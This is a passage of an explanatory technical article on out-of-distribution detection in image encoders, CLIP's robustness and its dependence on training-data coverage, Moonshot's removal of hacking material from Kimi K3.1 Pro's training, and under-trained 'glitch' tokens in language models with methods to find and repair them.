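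For many purposes this is the right thing to measure. The developer of a skin-lesion classifier wants to know whether a picture resembles the lesions the classifier was trained on, regardless of what other images the encoder was trained on. But the score does not always show whether an input is new to the encoder. An image of a kind common in pretraining gets flagged if the reference set lacks that kind, and an object absent from pretraining can pass if the encoder happens to represent it similarly to the reference images.

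A developer could in principle draw the reference set from the encoder's pretraining data. Barkley and colleagues did not try this, and many developers who use an encoder have no access to that data. Such a broad reference set would also be more likely to contain something similar to an unfamiliar input, making the input harder to spot.

Large pretraining collections also make testing harder because they may already contain the "unfamiliar" test images. If they do, a high AUROC is little evidence of how well the method detects objects that are new to the encoder. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) left large pretrained models out of its experiments for this reason.

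### Class names in place of reference images

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, makes it possible to define "familiar" in words. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and it learned from 400 million captioned images on the internet to give a picture and its caption similar representations. Yifei Ming and colleagues used this in 2022 for a detector called Maximum Concept Matching. The user lists the familiar classes and turns each into a phrase, such as "a photo of a dog". The score of an image x is

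S(x) = maxⱼ exp(cos(I(x), T(tⱼ))/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(I(x), T(tₖ))/τ)

where I(x) is the image's representation, T(tⱼ) is that of the j-th phrase, cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction, and τ controls how sharply the score responds to differences. A low score marks the image as unfamiliar.

Suppose the only classes are "dog" and "truck", and τ is 0.01. A photograph of a dog might have similarities of 0.28 to "dog" and 0.22 to "truck", which gives a score of 0.998. A lamp with similarities of 0.20 and 0.19 scores 0.73, so a suitable threshold would flag it as unfamiliar. A wolf with similarities of 0.26 and 0.20 scores 0.998, the same as the dog, because the formula has no third option and the score depends only on the difference between the two similarities.

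*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) reports results for this detector with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the familiar ones. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet pictures as familiar, the detector using a mid-sized CLIP model also accepted 31% of the nature photographs in one test collection and 57% of the close-ups of textures in another. The average over four collections was 42%.

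They then averaged the score over several of the encoder's layers instead of using only the last one, using unlabelled familiar images to choose the layers. This cut the average across the four collections to 31%, although the result on one collection worsened from 37% to 46%. Combining layers helped CLIP most reliably and also helped DINOv2, but less consistently.

Another remedy is to add names of things outside the familiar classes. NegLabel, a method from 2024, does this and scores an image by the share of its total similarity that falls on the familiar names. If the added names include "wolf" and the wolf picture's similarity to it is 0.29, the score drops from 0.998 to about 0.05. The method depends on having the right names in the list.

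### Mislabelled test images

A detector's test results are only as reliable as the test images. Researchers usually take ImageNet as the familiar collection and gather unfamiliar pictures from elsewhere. Some of the gathered pictures contain ImageNet objects, so a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. The NINCO paper reports finding some such pictures in every older collection it checked. Pictures from another source may also differ in style or framing, and a detector can reject them for that reason without recognising that the object is new.

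In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem by looking for unfamiliar pictures inside ImageNet itself. A recent project had rechecked the labels of all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set and left 2,597 without a class. For each of these, two annotators considered a description by GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and the ImageNet classes it most resembled, and a third annotator helped settle disagreements. They found that 655 pictures showed something identifiable from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 contained an object from one of the 1,000 classes, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980. Even among the 474 pictures the earlier project had marked as belonging to no class, 42% contained an object from one of the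 classes.

Detectors perform poorly on the 655 unfamiliar pictures. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on each of eight image classifiers, using the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures. The best combination used a frozen DINOv3 encoder with 6.7 billion weights and a single layer trained to classify ImageNet, but it still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar pictures. Its best AUROC was 81.0%, which makes its performance look much better than the acceptance rate does.

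The older collections are far easier than Fi-ImageNet-1k. With EVA02, another strong image model, the best detector accepted 16.9% of the pictures in NINCO as familiar, compared with 65.0% of those in Fi-ImageNet-1k. The new test is extreme by design, since every picture in it had misled the people who labelled ImageNet, and most unfamiliar inputs in practice will be less deceptive. But it covers the case that matters most to someone who relies on a detector, which is an unfamiliar object that looks like a familiar one.

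The image-text models did no better with the familiar class names alone. Across eight of them, the best such detector for each model accepted an average of 77.8% of the unfamiliar pictures. Adding names from a general dictionary lowered this to 74.6%. Rozumnyi and colleagues then used a language model to suggest 20 close relatives of every ImageNet class, about 19,600 names in all, and the average fell to 58.6%. When they supplied the correct names of the 522 things in the test, it fell to 13.8%, and one model reached 6.0%. The encoders' representations therefore contain most of the information needed to separate these pictures, but the detector also needs a list of names to look for. A developer cannot write that list for things nobody has anticipated.

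### Rankings that change with training

The finding that the choice of detector stops mattering is hard to reconcile with other researchers' results on smaller networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either explained alone, so a detector that did well with one recipe often did poorly with another.

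SCALE, a detector that adjusts the network's internal signals before scoring, had the best average rank, but its performance varied widely across training recipes. It did nearly its best on the standard recipe, which researchers typically use to develop such methods. Recipes that blend training images raised the classifier's accuracy but compressed its representations, which hurt detectors that depend on the strength of particular signals. Distance-based methods performed more consistently.

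The nearest-neighbour method was also less likely to mistake a hard familiar image for a new one. Krumpl and colleagues scored detectors separately on the familiar images that the classifier got right and those it got wrong. A detector based on the classifier's top probability scored 90.7% on the first group and 67.7% on the second, while the nearest-neighbour method scored 89.1% and 84.0%.

The best detector also depends on how unfamiliar the input is. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores on several image classifiers. Some were convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters. In these networks, scores based on the classifier's raw outputs did best on unfamiliar images that were close to the training data, and scores based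 on the geometry of the representations did better on more distant ones. Fine-tuned vision transformers followed a different pattern.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to use this to choose detectors. They measured how tightly each network clusters each class's representations, and used that to predict which detectors would do well, without any unfamiliar data. The predictions transferred from one convolutional network to another. There, they cut the shortfall from the best possible choice by 55–80% compared with the best single fixed detector. They failed on far-OOD images for self-supervised encoders, and on a group of 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

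These results do not refute Barkley and colleagues, whose two detectors converged only on much larger encoders. But the convergence may not extend to the other twenty or so methods, or to fine-tuned encoders.

### Red ink and black ink

Anthony and colleagues found a case where unfamiliar images are easier to detect when they resemble familiar ones, although near-OOD images are usually expected to be harder to detect for that reason. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign using photographs without pen marks, then tested whether detectors would flag photographs with ink on the skin. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is close to the lesions' colour, than for black ink. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white failed to notice someone in a black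 gorilla suit.

To rule out other differences between the photographs, the researchers digitally recoloured the colour charts in some of them, and most detectors still did better on lesion-like colours. They also trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Hearts appear bright in these images, and the Mahalanobis detector was better at catching bright squares pasted onto them than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts and trained new networks, the detector became better at catching dark squares. This is good evidence that the task itself causes the bias.

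The Mahalanobis formula suggests why the score discounts changes in ink colour. In the example with dogs and trucks, moving an input three units upwards from (3, 1) raises its score from 2 to 17, but moving it three units sideways raises the score only to 5, because the reference set varies a lot in that direction. Anthony and colleagues found that changes in ink colour tend to fall along such high-variance directions. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors.

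Most of the 40 detectors they tested showed the effect. Detectors that use internal representations lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC on dissimilar colours, compared with 1.5 points for those that use the classifier's output. This counts against the distance-based methods that held up best in the study by Krumpl and colleagues. The effect also matters in practice, because black ink lowered the lesion classifier's accuracy by 9 points and purple ink by 20. Each of these networks had learned one narrow task, so the experiments don't show whether a general-purpose encoder such as DINOv3 has the same weakness.

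### Limits in principle

Better encoders and formulas cannot prevent every failure, because a detector learns only from familiar inputs. Two situations can have identical training data but need different detectors. In the earlier example of two bell curves, with familiar numbers centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, the best detector treats larger numbers as more unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar numbers were centred on −2 instead, the best detector would treat smaller numbers as more unfamiliar. Additional familiar examples cannot show which situation applies, so no method can guarantee the best result in both.

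Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a theory that they first published in 2022. They consider a whole class of situations, each a pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, D. Detection is learnable for that class if some training method A satisfies

E[ sup_r AUC(r; D) − AUC(A(S); D) ] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

for every D in the class. Here S is a sample of n familiar inputs, AUC is the AUROC, and the supremum is the best value that any available scoring function r could achieve. In words, one method has to approach the best possible detector in every situation as familiar data accumulates.

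Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the class contains all situations, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, as the two bell curves do. If the class instead contains every non-overlapping pair of distributions, detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Small colour pictures meet that condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ of them, so the guarantee has little practical value. The more useful positive results cover narrower classes, including images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. The researchers advise against expecting any detector to work in every situation.

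Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability to let the amount of data needed vary between situations, with no fixed upper limit. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs was not sufficient for learnability, which disproved a conjecture from the 2022 work. Any finite sample of familiar inputs fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar, some of them arbitrarily close to the sample.

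Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some fixed distance τ from every possible familiar one. Garov and Chaudhuri give a procedure that accepts an input only if no situation consistent with the sample would make it unfamiliar. Under the distance assumption, the procedure accepts any input within τ of a reference input, which makes it the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. The number of reference inputs needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Dividing each direction into ten steps and putting one reference point in every cell takes 100 points in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty.

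An encoder can help by placing different kinds of things far apart and concentrating most of the variation in a few dimensions. Whether unfamiliar inputs end up more than τ away depends on which differences the encoder learned to represent. If training makes the encoder insensitive to a difference, as DINO's does with colour and blur, a detector that uses the representation may be unable to measure that difference.

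## An image-text model trained without drawings

CLIP, the image-text model behind several of these detectors, first drew attention because it could classify pictures in styles that earlier models handled poorly. Researchers test this with ImageNet-Sketch, which shows ImageNet's classes as black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes as paintings, patterns and other renditions. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs should get only about 14% of the sketches right if it gets 68% of new photographs right. OpenAI's CLIP scored 63% on the photographs, 42% on the sketches and 69% on the renditions. It did this "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet's labels, by choosing the class name whose representation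 was closest to the picture's.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that CLIP models reduced the usual drop in accuracy on such collections by up to 75%. This may be because CLIP learned something about objects that carries over from photographs to drawings, or because the 400 million web images it was trained on included so many drawings that the test pictures were already familiar to it.

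### Captions as training targets

CLIP trains on batches of N images with their captions, and the loss rewards matching them correctly:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log ( exp(cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)/τ) ) + log ( exp(cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(Iⱼ, Tᵢ)/τ) ) ]

Here Iᵢ and Tᵢ are the representations of the i-th image and its caption. The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for an image from all the captions in the batch, and the second how well it picks the right image for a caption. Suppose τ is 0.05 and a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 and 0.20 to two others. The model gives the right caption a probability of 0.67, so the loss is 0.41. If the similarities to the right caption and the least similar one were swapped, the loss would be 2.41.

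Whether CLIP's training is self-supervised is debatable. Nobody labels images for it, and the target (which caption goes with which image) comes with the data. But a person wrote each caption, and captions often name what the picture shows. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and found the name of the class in 94% of cases. SimCLR's target is a second distorted view of the same picture, which doesn't name what the picture shows. CLIP's developers called their method "natural language supervision". If CLIP's robustness comes from the captions, its results are a poor guide to models that learn from images alone.

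### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues tested the captions along with four other candidates: the number of training images, the choice of images, the phrases used at test time and the contrastive loss. Better classifiers usually do better on sketches too, so the researchers compared models by their effective robustness,

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f))

where β is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. It gives the accuracy on sketches, say, that one would expect from a classifier with a given accuracy on ImageNet.

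To test the effect of the captions, they trained a CLIP model on the 463,622 photographs with their Flickr text and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. The model trained with captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on the sketches. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that CLIP models trained on this captioned set typically lost more than half their ImageNet accuracy on shifted collections.

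Then they removed the captions from a collection of 14.8 million Flickr images that does make CLIP robust when used for training. They started with an encoder pretrained on the images alone using SimCLR, and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted collections, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions.

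Three other possible explanations for CLIP's robustness also failed. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's photographs showed little or no effective robustness. Changing the phrases at test time raised effective robustness only by making the model worse on ordinary photographs. Earlier researchers had found that training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules out the number of images. The remaining explanation is the choice of images. This is encouraging for self-supervised learning, because captions turn out to be mainly a convenient way to collect varied pictures. But these experiments could not show whether CLIP benefited from varied photographs or from drawings.

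### Removing the closest matches

LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, is the usual training set for open versions of CLIP. It contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. It classified 35% correctly when the closest training image was quite different, and up to 69% when it was a duplicate. A developer who still has the training data could treat low similarity as a warning that the model may misclassify an image.

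In 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried removing the matches from about 200 million deduplicated LAION images, to which they added ImageNet's photographs. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million images and left the collection no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet is.

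A CLIP model trained from scratch on what remained scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 68%, so its effective robustness was still about 31 points. The researchers concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's success, and they credited the scale and diversity of its data. They acknowledged that for a test sketch of a dog, for example, they had removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects in the training data.

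### Removing the style

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the drawings altogether. They sorted 19,000 LAION images by hand, counting pictures with fine texture as natural, pictures with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and the rest as ambiguous. They trained a classifier on most of these labels and ran it on the 200 million images, with strict thresholds to keep only the clear cases. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test collections in the same way because several "rendition" sets contained photographs.

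The table gives the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on 57 million images each.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half its accuracy on them and none on natural images. Putting 13 million renditions back restored the accuracy, so the ambiguous images that were also missing cannot be the main cause of the loss. Adding more natural images did not help much. As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, accuracy on most of the rendition collections stayed at around 40% of that of a model trained on equally many LAION images. No model in the study was trained on billions of natural images,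 but the trend gives little reason to expect a different result at that scale.

Even so, 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes, so some of what the model learned from photographs carries over to drawings. A model trained on no drawings at all may score slightly lower, since the filter was not perfect.

The results of the two pruning experiments need not conflict, because the experiments removed different things. The researchers ran their new classifier on the 2023 data and found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of even the version pruned against six test collections at once, compared with at least 7.9% of the unpruned LAION images. The earlier model could therefore learn from photographs of dogs and millions of drawings of other things, and lacked only drawings of dogs. The 2024 experiment removed the whole style, and CLIP did much worse.

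However, training CLIP on a few drawings of some objects does not guarantee that it will recognise drawings of others. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP on systematically constructed mixtures of styles and classes. The model needed a variety of styles in training to handle either a new style or a new pairing of a known style with a known class. New pairings could still fail, and accuracy on them was sometimes lower than on an entirely new style.

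When developers know which style is missing, they can add it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained on many natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy than a model trained on few. The model had apparently learned features from the photographs that were also useful for drawings, but it needed some drawings in its training data to use them.

### How accuracy grows with frequency

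Most things on the web are neither absent nor common. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as object classes and activities, occurred in five image-text training collections. An image counted only if both its caption and an automatic tagger indicated the concept. Across the CLIP models they tested, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

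accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(n)

The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of three CLIP models with the same architecture but different training collections. The columns group concepts by the number of matching images the researchers found.

| Training collection | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million images) | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
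| CC-12M (12 million) | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

For CC-12M, accuracy rises by 31.5 points over three tenfold steps, so b is about 10.5. If a concept has 3 images, adding 27 more raises accuracy by about ten points. If it has 3,000, the same gain takes 27,000 more, assuming the line continues that far. Collecting more of the web is therefore an inefficient way to teach a model about rare things.

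The trend persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test data, and it also appeared in a model trained only on synthetic images and captions. But part of the trend may reflect difficulty, because rare concepts often require fine distinctions between species or aircraft. To test rare concepts directly, Udandarao and colleagues gathered 130,000 pictures of 290 of the least frequent ones, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. One of OpenAI's larger CLIP models scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on these pictures. The best model they tested scored 83.4% and 71.9%, so stronger models narrow the gap.

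The researchers take all this as evidence against real zero-shot ability, but their figures for LAION-400M are harder to fit to that reading. With that dataset, accuracy was 51.8% on concepts with no matching images and 52.1% on concepts with one to ten. Some of the concepts with no matches surely did occur in the training data, since the researchers warn that their counts miss cases. But with CC-3M, accuracy on concepts with one to ten matches was only 12.0%. Unless missed cases account for most of the difference between the two datasets, a model's accuracy on a concept also depends heavily on what else it trained on.

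### Removing hacking lessons from a language model

Related data becomes a problem when a developer wants a model to lack a skill. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model whose weights it had promised to publish. Nobody can take back published weights, so Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training data to limit misuse.

Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at hacking as training went on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security-related text in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final adjustments, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

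Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts for comparison. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but left it highly capable. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that the released model matched a leading closed model from June 2026 on three simulated networks.

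The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training, gained 57 points over that score with the full data and 48 after the cuts. Security work requires reading code, finding errors and carrying out long plans, and ordinary programming tasks train all three. The model may have built much of its security skill by combining these abilities, as CLIP could recognise a sketch of a dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things.

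Maier describes cuts to mid-training and reinforcement learning, but not to pretraining. The pretraining data for a model of this size probably included plenty of writing about security, so the later training may instead have drawn out knowledge that was already there. Moonshot's comparison cannot separate the two explanations. That would require a model whose pretraining also left out security material, the equivalent of training CLIP on photographs alone.

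## Tokens that a language model never saw in training

It is usually hard to tell what a language model's pretraining data left out, except at the level of individual tokens. A model receives every prompt as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and some of those tokens hardly ever occur in the training data. Models have responded to them with unrelated words, insults or nothing at all.

### From text to embeddings

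A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single bytes (one byte per letter in plain English text), finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the sample, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. For example, "t" and "h" might become "th", and later "th" and "e" might become "the". Common words end up as single tokens, usually including the space before them, and rare words stay split into several tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

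The model stores a list of numbers for each token as one row of a large table. This list is called the token's embedding. Given token 43,453, the model looks up row 43,453, and the later layers work from that row. The rows start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the other weights.

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often on a smaller and different collection of text. A string can be common enough in the tokenizer's text to become a token but be almost absent from the model's training data.

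### " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across such tokens while studying how GPT models arrange their embeddings. They clustered the embeddings and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, expecting a representative word, but kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these lay close to the average of all the embeddings.

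When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". For " TheNitromeFan" it answered "182". A version of GPT-3 gave stranger replies, including "I can't hear you", invented spellings and, for "StreamerBot", "You're a jerk". Some replies changed between attempts even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token and so should give the same reply each time. They guessed that several continuations were almost equally probable, so rounding errors determined which one the model picked.

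They then asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It failed on a few thousand, and ChatGPT failed on 374 of those. The researchers classed about 133 of the 374 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The latter were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". By 14 February 2023 OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT, though GPT-3 still responded abnormally.

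### Where the strings came from

In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, the two researchers traced many of the strings to their sources. Several are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one post at a time. Willison notes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the user probably behind that token had made 163,477 posts there. Other tokens come from online shop software, from files of the game Kerbal Space Program, and from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game.

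Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI built the tokenizer on raw web text but trained the models on more carefully selected text. Later counts are consistent with this for the best-known tokens. *Glitch Token Catalog* searched the 20,610 files of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. A companion post, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, lists " SolidGoldMagikarp" as appearing in none of those files.

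Byte-pair encoding also produces rare tokens even when the data doesn't change, because it keeps the shorter tokens that it merges into longer ones. The token " practition" occurs in only 13 of the files, while " practitioner" occurs in 9,942, because the tokenizer uses the longer token whenever it can. Token numbers can help identify these leftovers, since they roughly follow the order in which the tokens were created. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090, so the shorter string seldom occurred without the longer one.

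A single document can be enough to put a token in a model's vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a language model for code, to one file that demonstrated how long a variable name can be in Java.

Rarity does not explain every case. The token ".[" was on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of weird tokens, yet it occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files.

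### What training does to an unused row

In each training step, an input embedding gets a gradient only if its token occurs in that step's text. The row of a token that never occurs therefore learns nothing. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step:

e ← (1 − ηλ) e

where e is the embedding, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.00003, an unused row has about 5% of its original length left after 100,000 steps. Without decay it stays at its random starting value. In both cases the later layers receive a vector that training never fitted them to handle, and they process it like any other.

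On the output side, unused tokens do get updates. To predict the next token, the model compares the vector h from its last layer with an output embedding uₜ for each token t, and the score uₜ·h determines the probability pₜ. Whenever t is not the right answer, plain gradient descent makes the change

uₜ ← uₜ − η pₜ h

An unused token t is never the correct next token, so every training step pushes its output vector uₜ away from the model's final hidden state h. Unused tokens all get similar pushes, so their vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo think this lets the model reliably give these tokens very low scores.

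This explains much of what Rumbelow and Watkins saw. When a model is asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it has no trained input embedding for the token, and training has made it unlikely to output the token. It could still write the name in smaller pieces, but nothing in its training showed which letters the token stands for. If unused tokens have nearly the same embedding, the model will also have trouble telling them apart, which may be why GPT-3 sometimes answered a request for one of these tokens with another.

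### Checking the whole vocabulary

A language model's vocabulary has at most a few hundred thousand tokens, so a developer can test every one before releasing the model, whereas nobody can test every possible picture. Anyone with the training data can also measure how unfamiliar a token is by running the tokenizer over the data and counting how often the token occurs.

Outsiders rarely have the data, so Land and Bartolo looked for traces in the weights. Some models have separate tables for input and output embeddings, and for these they used the length of the input embedding, because decay leaves unused rows short. Other models use one table for both purposes. For those they averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference vector u_ref, and computed

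C(t) = 1 − (uₜ · u_ref) / (‖uₜ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

A value near 0 means that token t points the same way as the unused ones.

They then took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and gave the model repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to come next. If a token's probability stayed below 1% on every prompt, they counted it as confirmed. On OLMo, a model with public training data, the scores closely tracked how often each token had occurred. The 2% shortlist of 993 tokens contained 175 confirmed tokens, and testing nearly the whole vocabulary found only 16 more.

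The table gives some of the results. "Confirmed" is the number of tokens that failed the prompting test.

| Model | Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4's, extended | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
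| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4's, extended | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |

Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a model's tokens failed the test. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer and trained the model on the same collection, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo used the same tokenizer but trained on other text, and 178 failed. GPT-J likewise shares a tokenizer with GPT-2 XL but had three times as many failures, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". That token was not among the confirmed cases in GPT-2, although the recreated training data does not contain it. The test sets a strict standard for failure, so a token can pass and still cause trouble in ordinary prompts.

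Closed models are harder to examine, but many share a tokenizer with an open one. Land and Bartolo tested OpenAI's models on tokens that had failed in open models. Every model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them.

### Models released since 2025

The problem persists. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison describes how the models mistook the token " Nameeee" for emoji or a mathematical expression.

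In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, their vocabulary of 201,088 tokens extends the one used for GPT-4o, so the weights also offer clues about OpenAI's closed models. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the length of every embedding and found about 936 very short ones. These belonged to reserved special tokens and single bytes, not usernames, and the tokens probably never occurred in training.

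Finke also asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The two meanings are close, so the model had probably learned something about the Abkhaz word even though it could not reproduce it. Other odd tokens in gpt-oss, including phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, have unusually long embeddings, so a search for short ones would miss them. The models translated some of these phrases correctly and failed on others. *GlitchMiner* (2024) avoids relying on a pattern in the embeddings by looking for tokens that make the model's next prediction most uncertain.

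*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and found that between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary was faulty. It counted a token as faulty if the model could not repeat it, spell it or count its characters. A model can miscount the letters of a token that appeared many times in its training data, so these figures do not mean that tokenizers have become much worse since 2024.

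*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that glitch tokens make up more than 2% of the tokens in three real-world datasets. Tokens that common are unlikely to be missing from the training data. Unseen tokens should be rare in ordinary use, though they can appear in code, database fields and usernames.

### Repairs

The most reliable remedy is to prevent under-trained tokens before training the model. Land and Bartolo advise developers to build the tokenizer on text that represents the model's training data, process both in the same way, and check for under-trained tokens after a small test run. They also suggest limiting how much a single document can contribute, which would have kept the Java variable name out of StarCoder2's vocabulary. Developers who find unused tokens can replace them with more common strings.

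Pruning a finished model's tokenizer is riskier. Tang and colleagues deleted the rules that join smaller tokens into faulty ones, so that the tokenizer would leave the smaller tokens separate. In Qwen3.8-27B this repaired 41% of the faulty tokens (about 12,000) but broke 6.5% of the normal ones (about 14,000). For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from assembling "Infrastructure", so the model received that word in three pieces, which it handled badly.

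Their own method, GlitchPatch, leaves the tokenizer and the model unchanged. For each faulty token, it searches for other ways to write the same string with normal tokens, tests the most promising on the model, and stores the best in a table. When a listed token appears in a prompt, a program replaces it with the stored tokens before the model receives the prompt. The text stays the same, and prompts without a listed token are unaffected. Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85% of the faulty tokens. The best rival method, which adds a small trained component to the model, repaired 71%.

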